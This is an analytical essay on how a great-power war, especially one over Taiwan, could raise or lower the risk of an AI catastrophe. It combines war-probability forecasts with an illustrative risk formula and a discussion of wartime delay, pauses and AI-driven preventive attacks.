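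*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues for taking an early war seriously because China might attack Taiwan for older reasons, before either government cared much about AGI. Most AI forecasters assume that any war over Taiwan would be largely about AI. When the post appeared in 2025, a prediction market put the chance of an invasion at about 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The author thought the 2027 figure was a bit high.

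The argument is weaker at the end of 2026. The White House has already signed an accord with AI companies, so it is hard to imagine the American government ignoring advanced AI at the start of a war. US officials also think a Chinese attack on Taiwan before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). An anti-corruption campaign has delayed China's military preparations, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials expect more danger from 2028 on if the governing party wins again.

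### War while developers are building it

If the war coincides with the final stage of AI development, its effects don't have to outlast it to matter. Safety norms matter most at this stage, because the tests before a system's release may be the last chance to prevent an irreversible mistake. Haste and secrecy do harm mainly by weakening those tests or excluding people who might find a flaw. State control could help or hurt, depending on what officials order.

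In the post on Taiwan, the author expects that if leaders came to see AGI as decisive during a war, there would be attacks on chip plants and data centers, secret government projects, assassinations and little room for safety research. The author adds that the two sides might sabotage each other badly enough to delay AGI significantly.

A war that begins before the final stage of AI development can still be under way during it. The war in Ukraine has already lasted more than four years, and a war that long would continue through the entire final stage if it started two years beforehand.

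### War after it exists

A war that starts after transformative AI exists cannot change how developers built it. State control then matters most, because the governments commanding the strongest systems would decide what to do with them during the war and after a victory.

The worst outcome might be a victor who used AI to impose its values on the world permanently. In 2022 Clare, writing as poppinfresh, put the chance of this at about 1 in 10,000 even if a great-power war occurred, multiplying a 1 percent chance that a totalitarian state would take over the world after the war by a 1 percent chance that its rule would then be unbreakable. The second number looks low if AI can do the work of police and soldiers, since past dictators always depended on people who might disobey. But Clare was right to count only permanent rule, which excludes a state that dominated the world for a century and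 then fell.

Transformative AI may also arrive in stages. A war after the first stage could still disrupt safety work on the next, more powerful systems.

### How likely a war is

In a note to the 2023 profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare refines the one in three chance of a great-power war before 2050 to about 30 percent. The figure covers any war with at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side and at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year.

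The estimate is a judgment based on history and forecasts. There have been about two great-power wars per century over the last 500 years, which implies a 2 percent chance each year. At that rate, a war before 2100 would be about 80 percent likely. Clare then allowed for the possibility that nuclear weapons, trade and other changes have made war rarer, which lowered the chance to 45 percent by 2100 and 22 percent by 2050. The final figure is higher than this calculation gives, and Clare considers 10 to 50 percent a reasonable range for the coming decades.

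A one-in-three chance over the 27 years from 2023 to 2050 is roughly 1.5 percent a year, or 7 percent over five years. The table converts other forecasts in the same way. The forecasts for particular pairs of countries come from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any great-power war before 2050 (Clare) | 2023 | 33% | 1.5% |
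| World War III before 2050 (Clare) | 2023 | 10% | 0.4% |
| US–China war before 2035 | June 2023 | 17% | 1.6% |
| US–China war before 2035 | January 2025 | 10% | 1.1% |
| US–China war before 2035 | November 2025 | 15% | 1.8% |
| China–India war by 2035 | January 2025 | 15% | 1.6% |
| US–Russia war before 2050 | January 2025 | 9% | 0.4% |

Clare gave the estimate for World War III in *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights*. The January 2025 forecasts come from a Metaculus page, and the November one answers a question posed by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021), in *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?*

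These forecasts are not very consistent with each other. In November 2025, forecasters gave a war between the United States and China a 15 percent chance before 2035 and also a 15 percent chance before 2050, which would leave no chance of a war starting between 2035 and 2050. Far fewer people had answered the 2050 question. The latest yearly rates for the three pairs of countries add up to more than twice Clare's rate for all great powers.

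In January 2026, the retired American general Charles Hooper considered a major war unlikely in the near term (Hooper, *How Likely Is a War With China?*, 2026). That same month, the Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong predicted intense competition but a lower risk of direct war through 2035, according to The East is Read's *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (2026).

For AI, the size of the war matters as much as its probability. A border war between China and India could kill 1,000 soldiers and count toward Clare's one-in-three chance of a great-power war without affecting any frontier lab. Clare's 10 percent chance of World War III is a better estimate of the risk of full mobilization, and it works out to only about 2 percent over five years.

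### What Clare's risk estimate leaves out

Clare also estimated a 0.05 to 2 percent chance that war seriously damages humanity's long-term future this century. The lower end starts from an estimate that nuclear weapons have a 0.01 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Clare assigned half of that, 0.005 percent, to a major war and assumed that biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional fighting would each add the same amount, for a total of 0.025 percent.

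The upper end comes from a statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in which each war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. With 50 wars in a century, the chance of extinction would be about 1.5 percent. Clare lowered this to 1 percent, partly because the model extrapolates from past wars to one more than 100 times as deadly as World War II. Clare then doubled both ends of the range to allow for wars that humanity survives but that permanently change its direction.

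The estimate covers only catastrophes that a war causes directly. It leaves out cases in which war breaks down cooperation between countries and someone then accidentally releases a catastrophically dangerous AI system. The argument about AI mostly concerns such accidents, so it needs a separate estimate.

### A formula for the added risk

Let *p* be the chance of a great-power war before transformative AI, *r* the chance of an AI catastrophe if there is no such war, and *m* the number by which a war multiplies *r*. Then:

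added risk = *p* × *r* × (*m* − 1)

Suppose the chance of war (*p*) is 10 percent, the risk of an AI catastrophe without a war (*r*) is 5 percent, and a war would multiply that risk by 1.5 (*m*). If a war did break out, the risk would rise from 5 to 7.5 percent, an increase of 2.5 percentage points. After accounting for the 90 percent chance of no war, the added risk is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percentage points.

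Now suppose war delays AI, which gives people time to make it safer. If *m* is 0.8, the added risk is 0.10 × 0.05 × (−0.2), or −0.1 percentage points, so the possibility of war slightly lowers the total risk from AI.

| Chance of war | AI risk without war | Multiplier | Added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.8 | −0.10 |
| 10% | 5% | 1.5 | +0.25 |
| 10% | 5% | 3 | +1.00 |
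| 10% | 20% | 1.5 | +1.00 |
| 4% | 5% | 1.5 | +0.10 |
| 27% | 5% | 1.5 | +0.68 |

All these inputs are illustrative. The chance of war and the risk without war affect only the size of the change in risk, while the multiplier also determines whether the risk rises or falls.

The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more likely it is that a great-power war will start first. At 1.5 percent a year, the chance of war reaches 10 percent after seven years. In an interview that Reed (2026) recorded in June, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. The chance of war within three years is 4 percent. If transformative AI takes until 2047, the chance is about 27 percent.

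Clare's 2022 model offers a starting point for the multiplier. Clare estimated that states had a 5 to 30 percent chance of deploying a dangerous new military technology without a great-power war, and a 30 to 70 percent chance with one. If they deployed it, the estimated chance of an existential catastrophe was 0.1 to 15 percent in peace and 0.5 to 25 percent in war. At the midpoints of these ranges, war makes deployment 2.9 times as likely and a catastrophe after deployment 1.7 times as likely, for a combined multiplier of almost five.

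That is probably too high for AI. States may keep a new weapon in storage until there is a war, but companies release new AI models every few weeks in peacetime. If people would deploy transformative AI even without a war, only the factor of 1.7 applies. Clare's ranges are also guesses about future weapons in general, and they don't account for the possibility that a war would delay the technology.

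A single multiplier also hides the effect of timing. If transformative AI is seven years away and the final stage takes 18 months, the 10 percent chance of war splits into about 8 percent for a war that starts before the final stage and 2 percent for one that starts during it. Suppose an early war multiplies the risk from AI by 0.8, because it delays AI and leaves time to recover, while a war during the final stage multiplies it by 2.5. The early wars then lower the risk by 0.08 percentage points and the late ones raise it by 0.15. The net effect is an increase of 0.07 points, even though four out of five possible wars would make AI safer.

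### Whether delay helps

Delay reduces risk only if people use the extra time well. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, slowing down gives safety researchers more time to build knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous, but it also means spending longer with systems that could cause a catastrophe at any moment. If a war doubles the length of the final stage, for example, the average monthly risk has to fall by more than half for the delay to help.

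A delay before dangerous systems exist avoids that problem, but it helps only if safety research continues. Suppose developers are 24 months from transformative AI when a war begins, and a chip shortage delays them by 15 months, giving them 39 months to work on safety. If the war cuts the rate of safety research by more than about 38 percent, they will complete less of it than they would have in peacetime. A cut of that size is plausible because safety researchers would also be short of chips.

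People who favor slowing AI down usually want a different kind of delay from the one a war might cause. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI labs more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. A war could easily produce the delay, but with more secrecy and more concentrated power.

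A lab that slows down because chips have stopped arriving also misses a benefit of pausing voluntarily. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a voluntary pause can lower risk even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. The number of chips keeps growing while the lab waits, so the lab gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster. In the paper's example, a pause helps only if it starts before month 12.8, because after that too little development remains for the lab to make up for the time spent waiting.

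The shortage would reduce one danger of a pause, during which unused chips can pile up and then allow a sudden burst of development when it ends. Researchers call this a compute overhang. If a war destroyed the chip plants, there would be few unused chips. But an overhang could still form if the armed forces took chips from the labs and returned them all at once when the fighting stopped.

Delay early in development may also come at the wrong time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under many assumptions, he finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. A war over Taiwan could do the reverse by slowing development and then giving a government a strong reason to deploy the finished system at once.

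Bostrom considers the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die of old age or disease during a long delay. When the initial risk is low, he recommends launching AGI as soon as possible, unless safety research is progressing exceptionally fast (quoted in Import AI, 2026). The formula counts only the chance of a catastrophe, so it makes delay look better than Bostrom's models do.

The leading country also needs its lead in order to pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, each month of pause uses up a month of lead. In the earlier illustration, a chip shortage cut the American lead from 25 months to 10. The United States could then pause for at most 10 months before China caught up, unless the two agreed to pause together. Root finds that shared risks from AI could create conditions for rivals to cooperate, but two countries at war would find it very hard to trust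 each other to stop.

A wartime delay is most likely to help if it comes early and the war ends years before transformative AI arrives. If the delay came during the final stage of AI development, lost cooperation and a smaller lead would probably outweigh the benefit of the extra months.

### Wars that AI itself could cause

AI might cause a war, but the formula treats war as independent of AI development. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make great-power conflict more likely. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI.

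*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, explains the danger using James Fearon's theory of why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One reason is that each side hides its strength, so they disagree about who would win. Satellites can photograph tanks and data centers, but they can't show how capable a rival's AI models are. The other reason is that a state may be unable to make a promise its rival can trust. According to the post, a country that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain an overwhelming advantage. Nobody could then make it keep its earlier promises, so its rivals might prefer to attack first.

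In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways the race could lead to a preventive attack and conclude that such a war is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If so, some of the wars that AI causes would come after the first AGI exists, and the formula would leave them out if that AGI were already transformative.

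Experts disagree about whether slower development would make such wars less likely. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's progress, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a war would probably destroy, but it still gives a reason to doubt that delay is always safer, since a longer period of uncertainty leaves more time for a war to start.

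If AI helps to cause the war, the formula's inputs are no longer independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be tense or calm. In the tense world, the chance of war is 18 percent and the AI risk without war is 8 percent, because rivals are already racing. In the calm world, both are 2 percent. The averages are still 10 and 5 percent, but with a multiplier of 1.5 the added risk is 0.37 percentage points instead of 0.25. Multiplying the averages underestimates the added risk because war is more likely in the world where AI is already more dangerous.

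The multiplier would change too. A war over AI would probably start close to the final stage of development, when both governments believed the technology would decide their future and had the most reason to skip tests. But the attacker would aim at the rival's data centers and chip plants, so this kind of war could also cause the longest delay.
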